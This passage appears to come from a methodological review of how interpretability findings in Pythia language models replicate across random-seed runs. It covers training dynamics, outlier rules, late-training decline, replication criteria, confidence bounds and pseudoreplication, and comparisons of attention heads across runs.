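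Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 new models, six each of the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV architectures, for only 4,000 steps. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities had correlations of at least 0.93, even between architectures. Mamba and RWKV do not use attention heads like Pythia's, so these models must produce similar predictions in different ways. Two 70M runs share an architecture, so their mechanisms are more likely to be similar, but their similar scores are not evidence that the mechanisms match.

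### Linguistic information inside the models

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a property of the text from a model's internal vectors. The probes covered seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities, references to the same person or thing, word meanings, sentiment and topic. For each token, the probe took a weighted sum of the vectors from every layer, with the weights learned in training. A penalty kept the probes simple, because a flexible probe can learn to label even random vectors.

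They tracked three quantities:

- **Macro-F1**, a measure of how well the probe classifies, with equal weight for each category.
- **Codelength ratio**, which measures how compactly the probe captures the labels, compared with a probe on the untrained model.
- **Subspace angle**, which measures how far the probe's directions move between one checkpoint and the next.

Macro-F1 began to rise around step 1,000 and had mostly leveled off by step 10,000. The spread between seeds was generally small. The average correlations between the training curves of different model sizes were 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. The paper concludes that small models strongly indicate how larger ones behave.

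That conclusion holds for the timing of learning, but the correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. Each one pools seven tasks over the whole of training. If every model starts with low scores, improves during the same period and does well on the same tasks, the correlation will be high even if the models differ a lot in other ways.

The probes also can't show where a model stores the information. If one run represents parts of speech mainly in layer 2 and another in layer 4, the probe can weight the layers differently and score equally well on both. Each run has its own probes, so high scores on all ten runs don't mean a direction from one run would work in another.

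### Training maps

A training map divides a run into stages using only its weights. For every checkpoint, van der Wal and colleagues calculated 14 statistics, including the average size of the weights, their variance and the spread of the weight matrices' singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors in different directions). They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assumes that a run moves through a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics. The fitted model assigns each checkpoint to one of these states.

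They used five states at every size, which makes four transitions if a run never returns to an earlier state. The table gives the average step at which each transition happens and how much that step varies across runs, leaving out the two unusual 410M runs.

| Size | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
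| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The paper's text gives much earlier times for the first three transitions, but these don't match its own table.

The 70M runs make their transitions at similar points in training. The timing of each transition varies between runs by about 3,000 steps at most, while the gaps between transitions are 22,000 steps or more. Two runs at step 45,000 are therefore almost certainly in the same state. At step 28,000, however, some runs have made the second transition and others have not. Researchers who want comparable checkpoints should avoid those near transitions.

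Some of this regularity probably comes from the learning rate, which follows the same schedule in every run and affects how quickly the weights grow or shrink. The maps are also too coarse to compare mechanisms. If two heads in the same layer swapped places, the sizes, averages and singular values of the weights would stay the same.

### Unusual runs

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers using each run's final accuracy on the four benchmarks that the models could do. They converted each accuracy to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average of the ten runs at that size, and treated a run as an outlier if its score was more than two standard deviations away. The only outliers they report are the two 410M runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4, and they found none at 70M.

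The two-standard-deviation rule works poorly with ten runs, because a bad run increases the standard deviation used to judge it. If one run fails and the other nine are identical, its z-score is −3, no matter how badly it fails. If two runs fail equally badly and the other eight are identical, both have a z-score of

$$-\sqrt{8/2} = -2$$

so neither is more than two standard deviations from the average. Two failures can hide each other completely.

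This makes it puzzling that the rule flagged both 410M runs. In the paper's fit to average final performance, seed 4 has a value of about −2.8 and seed 3 only about −0.6. (The paper calls these values regression coefficients, but they behave like predicted z-scores.) With seed 4 so low, seed 3 could hardly have fallen below −2 on any benchmark.

The rule should also produce false alarms. If accuracy followed a normal distribution, about 3.5 percent of z-scores would lie beyond the limits by chance. Ten runs at each of five sizes, tested on four benchmarks, give 200 z-scores, so about seven should be outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues found fewer, so they may have applied the rule more strictly than they describe. They call the rule a simple heuristic and say that a formal test would need more benchmarks. A better rule would compare each run with the average and standard deviation of the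 other nine.

Other evidence also suggests that seed 3 is unusual. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated which kinds of text moved a model's weights closest to their final values at each stage of training. At 410M, seeds 0 and 1 showed similar patterns, but seed 3 was clearly different. The paper did not test seed 4.

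Seeds 3 and 4 also stand out in the training maps. The other 410M runs go through the states in order, but these two enter one state early, skip the next and later return to an earlier one. They depart from this order well before their accuracy falls.

The maps did not work as an early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues predicted each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. For the 410M runs, these counts explained 99 percent of the variance, although much of that variance comes from one very bad run. Predictions that used only the first part of training were unreliable until that part reached about step 120,000 out of 143,000.

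For the 70M runs, the counts explained 41 percent of the variance, which is no evidence of a real relationship. The five counts always add up to 154, so only four of them can vary freely, and fitting four random variables to ten runs would explain 44 percent on average.

None of the ten runs at 70M is an outlier, which suggests that none failed outright. There is therefore no obvious reason to exclude any from a replication, but a run could have normal accuracy and still contain an unusual circuit.

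### Late decline and the choice of checkpoint

Most of the small models get worse at some tasks late in training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models. The median across seeds also drops, so the decline is typical of the training recipe rather than of one run. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that training loss in the original 70M run reached its minimum near step 50,000 and then rose.

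The losses can be substantial. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, compared the best and final checkpoints of Pythia-160M:

| Benchmark | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| LAMBADA | 40.3% | 38.0% |

Godey and colleagues attribute the small Pythia models' decline in performance to the "softmax bottleneck". The final matrix in a 70M model turns a vector of 512 numbers into scores for about 50,000 tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only 512 independent ways, which may be too few to represent all the patterns in real text. When they restricted the final matrix of larger models to fewer than 1,000 dimensions, predictions became noticeably worse. They also found that a few directions suddenly came to dominate the final matrix of the small Pythia models at around the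 time performance fell.

The bottleneck can't be the whole explanation, since a fixed limit on what a model can represent would explain why it stops improving but not why it gets worse. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that a narrow final layer also disrupts learning, because more than 95 percent of the training signal is lost passing back through it, which could help explain the decline.

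In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against the simple account. They trained a 14M model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that attention and the feed-forward block ran in sequence instead of in parallel. This model had the same narrow final layer but did not decline. Another of their 14M models, trained on less text with smaller batches, came to rely on far fewer directions in its final matrix and did not decline either. They suggest that Pythia's parallel layout may contribute to the decline. That is plausible, but establishing it would take more than one run of each design.

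The final checkpoint of a small Pythia model is not always its best. If a circuit is weaker at step 143,000 than at step 50,000, this may be part of a general decline in the model. Researchers should therefore compare runs at several steps, not only the last.

The choice of checkpoint matters early in training too. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna". At step 2,000, the original 160M run ranked the correct name above the other only 32 percent of the time, well below chance, although its overall language-modeling loss was steadily falling. By the end of training, it was almost always right. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine other 160M runs they tested, with an average low point of 28 percent.

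The effect of an intervention can also reverse during training. Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the residual stream at the second "Tom" in sentences like this one, which increased the original run's preference for the correct name at step 2,000 but decreased it at the end of training. Two researchers who did this experiment on different checkpoints of the same run could reach opposite conclusions about what that part of the computation does.

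### Repeating a run with the same seeds

Retraining with identical seeds can still produce a noticeably different model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) retrained Pythia-160M with the original seeds and the same version of the training code, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32, which changes the rounding.

They compared models through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from apparently unrelated data. They trained a "teacher" to favor an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers. The preference transfers most strongly when teacher and student start as the same model. The table shows the median increase in the student's probability of naming the animal, among students that exceeded every control.

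| Teacher and student | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different batches | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same batches | 1.9 |
| Both different | 0.8 |

Transfer between the original model and its repeat was only about as strong as transfer between models with the same starting weights but different batches. By this measure, changing the hardware mattered about as much as changing the data order. This result does not show that the repeat lost any particular mechanism, because transfer may depend on fine numerical details that don't affect whether a circuit exists.

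Tang and colleagues also found that the three 160M runs labeled as having new weight seeds don't have new starting weights. Their step-0 checkpoints contain new random weights, but at step 1 their weights are exactly those of the original run. They then train on the original run's batches, so they are imperfect repeats of that run, with a small difference left over in the optimizer.

The runs with new data seeds share the original's starting weights, but their batches don't match those of the ordinary seed runs with the same numbers. The released 160M models therefore can't separate the effects of the two seeds in the way their names suggest. Comparing step-0 weights would not reveal the problem.

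The weight-seed runs had the same starting weights, so the very similar patterns that Nishida and colleagues found across them are not evidence about the effect of starting weights. They had taken the similarity as a sign that starting weights may matter less than data order. Dahiya and Blondin's nine extra runs also include some with supposedly new starting weights, so they provide fewer than nine independent replications.

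By the end of training, the weights of these accidental repeats differed from the original's about as much as the weights of the runs with different batches did. Some of the variation among the ten 70M runs may also be unrelated to the seed.

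## What counts as a replication, and what nine runs can show

Suppose a researcher reports that head 3 in layer 2 of Pythia-70M attends to the previous token. Checking head 3 in layer 2 of the nine seed runs would not test whether the finding replicates, because head numbers don't correspond between runs.

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up the outputs of its eight heads and the order doesn't affect the sum. Even if all nine seed runs had a head with the same function in layer 2, it would be number 3 in only about one of them, by chance. The layer number is less arbitrary, because layers run in sequence and a head in a later layer receives different input.

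Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper that finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. If the head numbers are dropped, it is unclear what the paper claims about any other model. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying training dynamics, notes that researchers typically don't know whether the circuits they find in GPT-2 Small would exist in a version trained with another random seed.

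### Five ways for two mechanisms to correspond

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains are wired identically. They compare cells by features such as gene expression, connections and apparent function. Trott proposes five similar comparisons for language models. The table applies them, with invented thresholds, to a head that attends to the previous token.

| Correspondence | A testable sentence about the nine seed runs |
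|---|---|
| Function | In every run, removing the head lowers accuracy at copying repeated text by at least 15 percentage points. |
| Timing | In every run, the head first gives over half its attention to the previous token between steps 512 and 2,000. |
| Position | In every run, the head is in one of the first three layers. |
| Relation to other parts | In every run, removing the head disables an induction head in a later layer. |
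| Location in weight space | In every run, after alignment, the head's weights are closer to those of its counterpart in the original run than to those of any other head there. |

A finding can replicate in some of these ways but not others. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, the ability to disambiguate words developed similarly across the 14M runs, but the layer containing the key heads varied. Saying only that the mechanism did or did not replicate would be too vague.

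Trott's best candidate for a general mechanism is the induction head, which meets four of the five criteria: function, timing, relative position and relation to other parts. To Trott's knowledge, nobody had tested the fifth, location in weight space. The match on relation is weaker evidence than it seems, because an induction circuit is defined partly by the induction head working with a previous-token head. The relation is a separate test only if the researcher first identifies both heads without using it.

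Position can mean an absolute layer number or a relative depth, such as halfway through the model. All 70M runs have six layers, so they can't show which matters.

### Objections to looking for general mechanisms

One could object that interpretability describes individual models, so its findings don't need to generalize. Trott agrees that generalization wouldn't matter if that were the goal, but replies that the field seems to be looking for universal circuits, and that its task would be far more manageable if they existed. Facts about a single model are worth knowing when millions of people use it, so the objection has some force there, but it has almost none for Pythia-70M, which researchers study mainly as an example of language models in general.

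Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in any new model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe how thousands of circuits resemble one another, and that a theory of when they do is a sign of progress. If a tool can easily find circuits in one run, researchers can also apply it to all ten, so automation makes replication easier without making it unnecessary.

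The most serious objection is that two circuits are the same if they do the same job. Trott concedes that function is the minimum standard and probably the only strictly necessary one, but argues that the other correspondences can strengthen the case that two circuits are alike, and that differences in timing or position may be informative in themselves.

This seems right, partly because function is hard to identify. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and several circuits can fit one algorithm. Two researchers could therefore give the same description of two runs that work differently.

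Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models are equivalent without describing the algorithm they use. They make variants of one model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They measure whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the second model. If the variants are no closer, the two models count as equivalent.

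They tried this on 100 variants of each of six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 on average with one another, but 0.01 with the two that count. The method still requires the researcher to know which components are outside the circuit. The experiments on trained language models compare sizes and families, so we don't yet know how well the method works for comparing models trained with different seeds.

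### When a test counts as a replication

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study in which a positive result would raise confidence in an earlier claim and a negative result would lower it. If a negative result would only show that the claim has limits, the study tests generalizability instead.

By this standard, looking in a 12B model for a circuit found in a 70M model is usually a test of generalizability, because a researcher who fails to find it can say that larger models work differently. A failure to find it in a seed run is much harder to explain away. If the claim is about 70M models trained by the Pythia recipe, a seed run without the circuit is a counterexample.

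A replication can still fail because of a condition that no one knew mattered. Nosek and Errington describe Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which showed that nerves send chemical signals. Others failed to repeat it, and it later emerged that Loewi had used winter frogs while they had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. A result in Pythia could similarly depend on the checkpoint or the version of the Pile. But researchers can easily invent such explanations after a failure, so they should decide which conditions matter before they see the results.

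They also need to decide how closely the results must agree. *Replicability and replication in the humanities* distinguishes three levels: the same direction, the same direction with a similar effect size, and both of these with similar statistical uncertainty. If removing a head lowers accuracy by 30 points in the original run and by 2 points in a seed run, the results agree in direction but not in effect size.

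### Counting successes in nine runs

Suppose a finding holds in all nine seed runs. This doesn't mean that it would hold in every future run, because a finding that holds in 90 percent of runs would also pass nine tests in a row fairly often. If $p$ is the true rate, and the runs are independent, the chance of nine successes is $p^9$. The lowest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

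$$p^9 = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.72$$

Nine successes out of nine support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the finding holds in at least 72 percent of such runs. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound; the two-sided interval starts at 66 percent. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calls the method exact because its true confidence level never falls below the stated one.

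With eight successes, the bound is the rate at which eight or more would occur 5 percent of the time:

$$p^9 + 9p^8(1-p) = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.57$$

| Runs in which the finding holds | One-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 72% |
| 8 of 9 | 57% |
| 7 of 9 | 45% |
| 6 of 9 | 34% |
| 5 of 9 | 25% |

The exact method is conservative, as Thulin points out, and approximate methods give tighter bounds. The Jeffreys method, for example, gives a lower bound of about 81 percent for nine successes out of nine. But nine runs are too few for any reasonable method to provide evidence that a mechanism is universal. A researcher using the exact method would need 29 successes out of 29 to show that a finding holds in at least 90 percent of runs. Even if a finding held in all 25 MultiBERTs, the lower bound would be only 89 percent.

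The original run shouldn't count as a tenth success. The researcher made the claim after seeing that run, so the run couldn't have contradicted it. Counting it would wrongly raise the bound to 74 percent. The decoupled runs at 160M shouldn't count as extra successes either, since they share starting weights with the original run.

Nine runs can also easily miss rare variants. If 10 percent of runs solve a task in a different way, the chance that none of the nine does so is $0.9^9$, or 39 percent. The chance of missing a variant is 13 percent if it occurs in 20 percent of runs, and 63 percent if it occurs in 5 percent.

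For a numerical effect, the simplest test is the sign test. If the effect were equally likely to be positive or negative in each run, all nine runs would show the predicted sign with probability $0.5^9$, or about 0.002. The probability is about 0.02 for eight or more runs and 0.09 for seven or more. A low p-value is good evidence that the effect usually has that sign, but it doesn't show that the effect is large or that every run has it.

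The sign test can also be too easy to pass. Removing almost any head does some damage, so all nine runs may get worse even if the head isn't special. Comparing the damage with that from removing other heads in the same layer addresses this.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows the risk of using only one such comparison. In Pythia-1B, removing one random set of heads gave a score of 36 percent on a copying test, while eight other random sets averaged 8 percent. The paper recommends at least five random sets when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign. In Pythia-70M, a researcher studying a single head can simply test all seven others in its layer.

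Searching each run for the head can also turn up a match by chance. Each 70M run has 48 heads, and one of them must have the highest score on any measure. If each head had a 5 percent chance of passing a threshold by accident, independently of the others, 91 percent of runs would contain at least one head that passed, and there would be a 45 percent chance that all nine runs did. A claim that "such a head exists" therefore needs a threshold that heads very rarely pass by accident.

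Statistically significant agreement on the head's layer would not show that its position usually replicates. If the head were equally likely to be in any of the six layers, four or more of the nine runs would match the original run's layer less than 5 percent of the time. Four matches would therefore be statistically significant, even though the head was in a different layer in the other five runs.

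### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

A researcher can test each run on thousands of prompts and collect tens of thousands of measurements, but for a claim about the training recipe, the sample size is still nine. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, distinguish the units an experimenter randomizes from the units the experimenter measures, and only the randomized units add to the sample size. In the Pythia runs, the seed randomizes whole training runs. Prompts, tokens, heads and checkpoints are measurements within a run, so the nine runs' 1,386 checkpoints don't increase the sample size.

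Counting non-independent measurements as independent samples is called pseudoreplication, and it can cause severe errors. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, simulates ten measurements on each of two rats from a population with a true mean of 50. Treating these as 20 independent values gives a 95 percent interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. The second interval is too wide to be useful for most purposes, but it correctly reflects how little we can learn about all rats from two.

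A mixed-effects model handles this by estimating the variation between runs separately. Let $y_{ij}$ be the effect of removing a head in run $i$ on prompt $j$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect, $u_i$ is the amount by which run $i$ differs from it, $v_j$ does the same for prompt $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. The model treats the $u_i$ as random draws from a distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_u$, which is what it means for the seed to be a random effect. With $R$ runs and $P$ prompts, the standard error of the average effect is

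$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RP}}$$

Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. The table gives an example with standard deviations of 10 points between runs, 20 between prompts and 30 for the remainder.

| Runs | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 3.3 |
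| 36 | 100 | 2.7 |

With one run, the standard error cannot fall below 10 points, and the researcher would not know this because a single run gives no estimate of $\sigma_u$.

The choice of prompts also matters. Sellam and colleagues recommend a "Multi-Bootstrap", which repeatedly resamples both the runs and the test examples to measure how much a result varies. When they compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, the Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.13, while resampling only the runs gave 0.005 and resampling only the examples gave 0.053. Ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

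Nine runs are just about enough for a mixed-effects model. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, report that ecologists usually want at least five to eight groups, psychologists 10 to 20 and sociologists 30 to 50. The estimate of $\sigma_u$ from nine runs is rough. If the runs follow a normal distribution, its 95 percent interval is from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate.

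If a researcher enters the accuracies before and after the removal as separate measurements, the statistical model must also let the size of the drop vary between runs, as well as the starting accuracy. Oberpriller and colleagues found that leaving out variation in the size of an effect leads to overconfident results. When every run has the same prompts, it is simpler to calculate the average drop for each run and analyze the nine averages.

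### Why 36 pairs are not 36 observations

Some measures, such as the similarity of two runs' representations, are defined only for pairs of runs. Nine runs form 36 pairs, but each run belongs to eight of them, so one odd run affects eight results. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, describe the same problem in studies of conflict between countries, where a new leader in one country can change its relations with all the others.

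In their simulations, the error for a pair of units $i$ and $j$ is

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \alpha_i + \alpha_j + \nu_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ belong to the two units and $\nu_{ij}$ belongs only to the pair. If all three terms have a variance of 1, a single pair has a variance of 3. For the average over all pairs of nine runs, the variance is

$$\frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{36} \approx 0.47$$

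The 36 pairs provide only as much information as about six independent pairs, since 3 divided by 0.47 is about 6.4. Treating them as independent would give a standard error less than half the true size.

Comparing every run with a single reference run gives a worse estimate of the average similarity. McCann used seed 1 as the reference for the other eight 70M seed runs. Under the same assumptions, those eight pairs provide only as much information as 2.4 independent pairs, and if seed 1 were unusual, it would skew all eight comparisons. A fixed reference is fine if the claim is about similarity to that run.

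Aronow and colleagues offer a general correction for shared members, but they found it reliable only with about 50 to 100 units. With nine runs, it is safer to drop each run in turn and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### A worked protocol

The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher has found a head in pythia-70m that attends to the previous token, and believes the model needs it to copy repeated text. Before examining any seed run, the researcher writes down five decisions.

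1. **Claim.** Every 70M run trained on the standard Pile has such a head, in any layer, and needs it for copying. This is a claim about function. A secondary claim is that the head is in the same layer as in the original run.
2. **Metric.** In each run, the candidate is the head with the highest average attention to the previous token on one set of passages. The effect is the drop in copying accuracy on a separate set of texts when the head's output is replaced by its average. The seven other heads in the layer serve as controls.
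3. **Checkpoint.** The main test uses step 45,000, which is well away from the transitions that van der Wal and colleagues found in the 70M runs. A second test uses step 143,000.
4. **Failure threshold.** In the original run, removing the head costs 30 points and no control costs more than 4. A seed run passes if its candidate costs at least 15 points and more than any control. The claim replicates if at least eight of the nine runs pass.
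5. **Exclusions.** A run that cannot copy text even when intact is untestable, and the researcher reports it separately. Since van der Wal and colleagues found no outliers at 70M, no run is excluded for poor benchmark scores.

The eight-run rule is fairly demanding. A claim that is true of 95 percent of runs would pass 93 percent of the time, but one true of 75 percent would pass only 30 percent of the time, and one true of half would pass 2 percent of the time. Excluding runs also weakens what the test can show, since seven successes out of seven support a lower bound of only 65 percent.

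Suppose the drops in the nine seed runs are 31, 27, 24, 33, 19, 28, 22, 26 and 6 points, and each candidate beats its controls. Eight runs pass, so the claim replicates by the rule set in advance. The lower bound on the true pass rate is 57 percent. All nine effects have the predicted sign, which gives a p-value of 0.002. The average drop is 24 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 18 to 30.

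The drop has a standard deviation of 8 points across the nine seed runs, so a tenth run could plausibly show a drop of anywhere from 5 to 43 points. Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where the original model falls among its repeats. The original model's drop of 30 points is within the range of the seed runs but larger than the drop in seven of the nine.

If the head is in the original run's layer in only five runs, the claim about position fails under the same eight-run rule. The researcher might then look at the run with the 6-point drop and find that two heads share the task. That would be a new hypothesis, and the same nine runs could not test it fairly because it came from looking at them. The researcher could prepare for this by using three seed runs for exploration and saving six for the test, although the bound would then be only 61 percent even if all six succeeded.

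## Attention heads and circuits compared across runs

Three published studies have used Pythia's repeated runs to compare attention heads, or a behavior that depends on them. In all three, the runs went through similar changes early in training. The heads were less consistent and often appeared in different layers. Only one study includes the 70M seed runs, and none has removed the matching heads from a whole set of seed runs to check that they have the same function.

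### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott measured 1-back heads in nine seed runs at each of four sizes: 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. The test sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. At 16 checkpoints, Trott calculated every head's 1-back score (its average attention to the preceding token) and recorded the model's highest score as $M$.

In every run, $M$ stayed low for several hundred steps and then rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the runs at all four sizes explained 95 percent of the variance. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

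Trott then calculated the correlation between each pair of runs' trajectories, which averaged 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Trott reports standard deviations of 0.04 within a size and 0.003 between sizes, but these have probably been swapped. Correlations were higher between larger models, and that trend alone would produce a spread of about 0.02 between sizes, more than the reported 0.003.

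A correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that two runs have similar timing. If two runs each jumped from a low score to a high one near the twelfth of 16 checkpoints, but one jumped a checkpoint later, their correlation would be only about 0.86. Correlation can't detect timing differences that fall between checkpoints, however. If one run jumped at step 520 and another at step 990, their correlation would be 1, because there is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Correlation also ignores the height of the curve, so a run that peaks at 0.5 can correlate closely with one that peaks at 0.9.

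The highest score in the model doesn't have to come from the same head throughout training. One head could score highest at step 2,000 and another at step 143,000, and the curve for $M$ would still look smooth.

The heads' positions were much less consistent across runs. In the 14M runs, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 or layer 4. Across all four sizes, average attention to the previous token was lower in later layers, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The results for position changed when Trott divided each head's 1-back attention by its attention to the current token, but the results for timing did not.

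These results all concern attention patterns. Trott did not remove any heads, so the study can't show that the 1-back heads in different runs have the same effect on predictions.

### Heads that help settle a word's meaning

Pamela Rivière and Trott went further in *Start Making Sense(s)*, although they carried out most steps of the study on one run per model size. They studied nouns with more than one meaning, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the noun's meanings were in each pair of sentences. If a model separates the meanings as people do, its vectors for the noun should be further apart in pairs that people rated as less related.

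The score was $R^2$, the share of variation in the human ratings that these distances explain. The original 14M run reached 0.15 and the original 410M run 0.52, compared with 0.64 for agreement among people. The 14M run was close to its final score by step 2,000.

To find the heads responsible, Rivière and Trott measured how much attention each head gave from the noun to the word that settles its meaning (from "lamb" to "marinated"). They looked for heads whose attention to that word rose at the same time as $R^2$. In the 14M run, two heads in layer 3 stood out. Head 2 gave that word 76 percent of its attention on average.

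There is an obvious problem with this method. In every test sentence, the deciding word comes immediately before the noun, so an ordinary 1-back head would get a high score without doing anything related to meaning. The study tested for this in three ways:

- **Subtraction:** they compared each head's attention to the deciding word with its attention to preceding tokens in general. Both 14M heads showed extra attention to the deciding word, although only head 2 still did at the end of training.
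- **Distance:** they added a phrase, as in "marinated kind of lamb". Head 1 still attended to "marinated", but head 2 mostly switched to "of".
- **Part of speech:** they used sentences in which a verb settles the meaning of a noun, or a noun settles the meaning of a verb. Mostly different heads, in layer 6, responded to these.

Head 2 is largely a 1-back head with some preference for modifiers, and head 1 does something more specific. Neither is a general word-sense head. In the 410M run, several heads passed all of these tests reasonably well.

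Finally, Rivière and Trott ablated the target heads by zeroing the weights that control where each head attends, or by resetting them to their values at step 1. They did the same to two other heads in the same layer as controls. In the 14M run, zeroing the target heads lowered the $R^2$ of layer 3 by about 0.03 more than zeroing the controls, a substantial loss from a total of 0.15. Removing head 1 did more damage early in training, and removing head 2 did more later. In the 410M run, the effect was about thirty times smaller, and absent in the best layer. Other heads may perform the same function there, since the model has 16 times as many.

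Only the first stage of this method was applied to the nine 14M seed runs. $R^2$ rose at similar checkpoints in each run, and attention to the deciding word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

A new behavioral test compared the probability of phrases in normal order ("wooden beam") with the reverse ("beam wooden"). All nine runs learned the normal order in sudden steps at around the same time, and progress on this test predicted progress in separating meanings.

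They did not repeat the distance test, the part-of-speech test or the ablation in the seed runs, so we don't know whether the leading head in each run resembles head 1 or head 2, or whether removing it would do any harm. Many of the leading heads could be ordinary 1-back heads. Trott used the same nine runs and also found the strongest 1-back heads in layers 3 and 4. The two studies may therefore have found many of the same heads, so their agreement about position should count as little more than one result.

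All nine runs have their leading head in layer 3 or 4. If each head were equally likely to be in any of the six layers, all nine would fall within the same two layers less than once in a thousand times. The finding that the leading head is near the middle of the model therefore replicates, but the more specific finding that it is in layer 3 does not.

The distance test would be the most useful to repeat. It needs only new sentences and a forward pass through each model, and it would separate the two kinds of head in all nine runs.

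### A temporary preference for the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin investigated why Pythia models do worse than chance, early in training, on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". For a while, the models give "Tom" a higher probability than the correct answer, "Anna". The researchers call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor.

It measures the preference by the logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities:

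$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Anna}) - \text{logit}(\text{Tom})$$

A positive value means that the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the incorrect one. Accuracy is the share of sentences with a positive value, so chance is 50 percent.

In the original 160M run, the average logit difference was lowest at step 2,000, at −0.75. "Below chance" refers only to the choice between the two names. On nearly 99 percent of the sentences, the model's top prediction at that step was some other word.

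The proposed cause is that two mechanisms develop at different times. Some heads copy names from earlier in the sentence, which increases the score of "Tom". Later in training, another head starts to lower the score of a repeated name. At the lowest point, the copying heads already work, but the suppressing head still has little effect.

Dahiya and Blondin tested both parts of this account in the original run. They identified 21 of its 144 heads as harmful and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, which raised the logit difference by 0.80. In a separate comparison, replacing the outputs of the chosen set raised it by 1.09, while doing the same to 200 sets of similar heads never raised it by more than 0.06.

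They also replaced the information that the harmful heads read at the first "Tom" with information from a sentence that had another name in that position. The heads then increased the other name's score, which is good evidence that they copy names rather than merely happening to favor the wrong answer.

The suppressing head is in the ninth of the model's twelve layers. At step 2,000, it gave under 1 percent of its attention to the second "Tom". At step 3,000 it gave 85 percent, and by the end of training 93 percent. When the researchers copied this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. This closed 35 percent of the gap between the floor and the finished model, so the head explains only part of the difference.

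### The token edit in nine more 160M runs

In a simpler test, Dahiya and Blondin changed the sentence rather than the model, replacing the second "Tom" with a third name, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Paul gave a ball to". If repeating "Tom" causes the wrong preference, the logit difference should rise.

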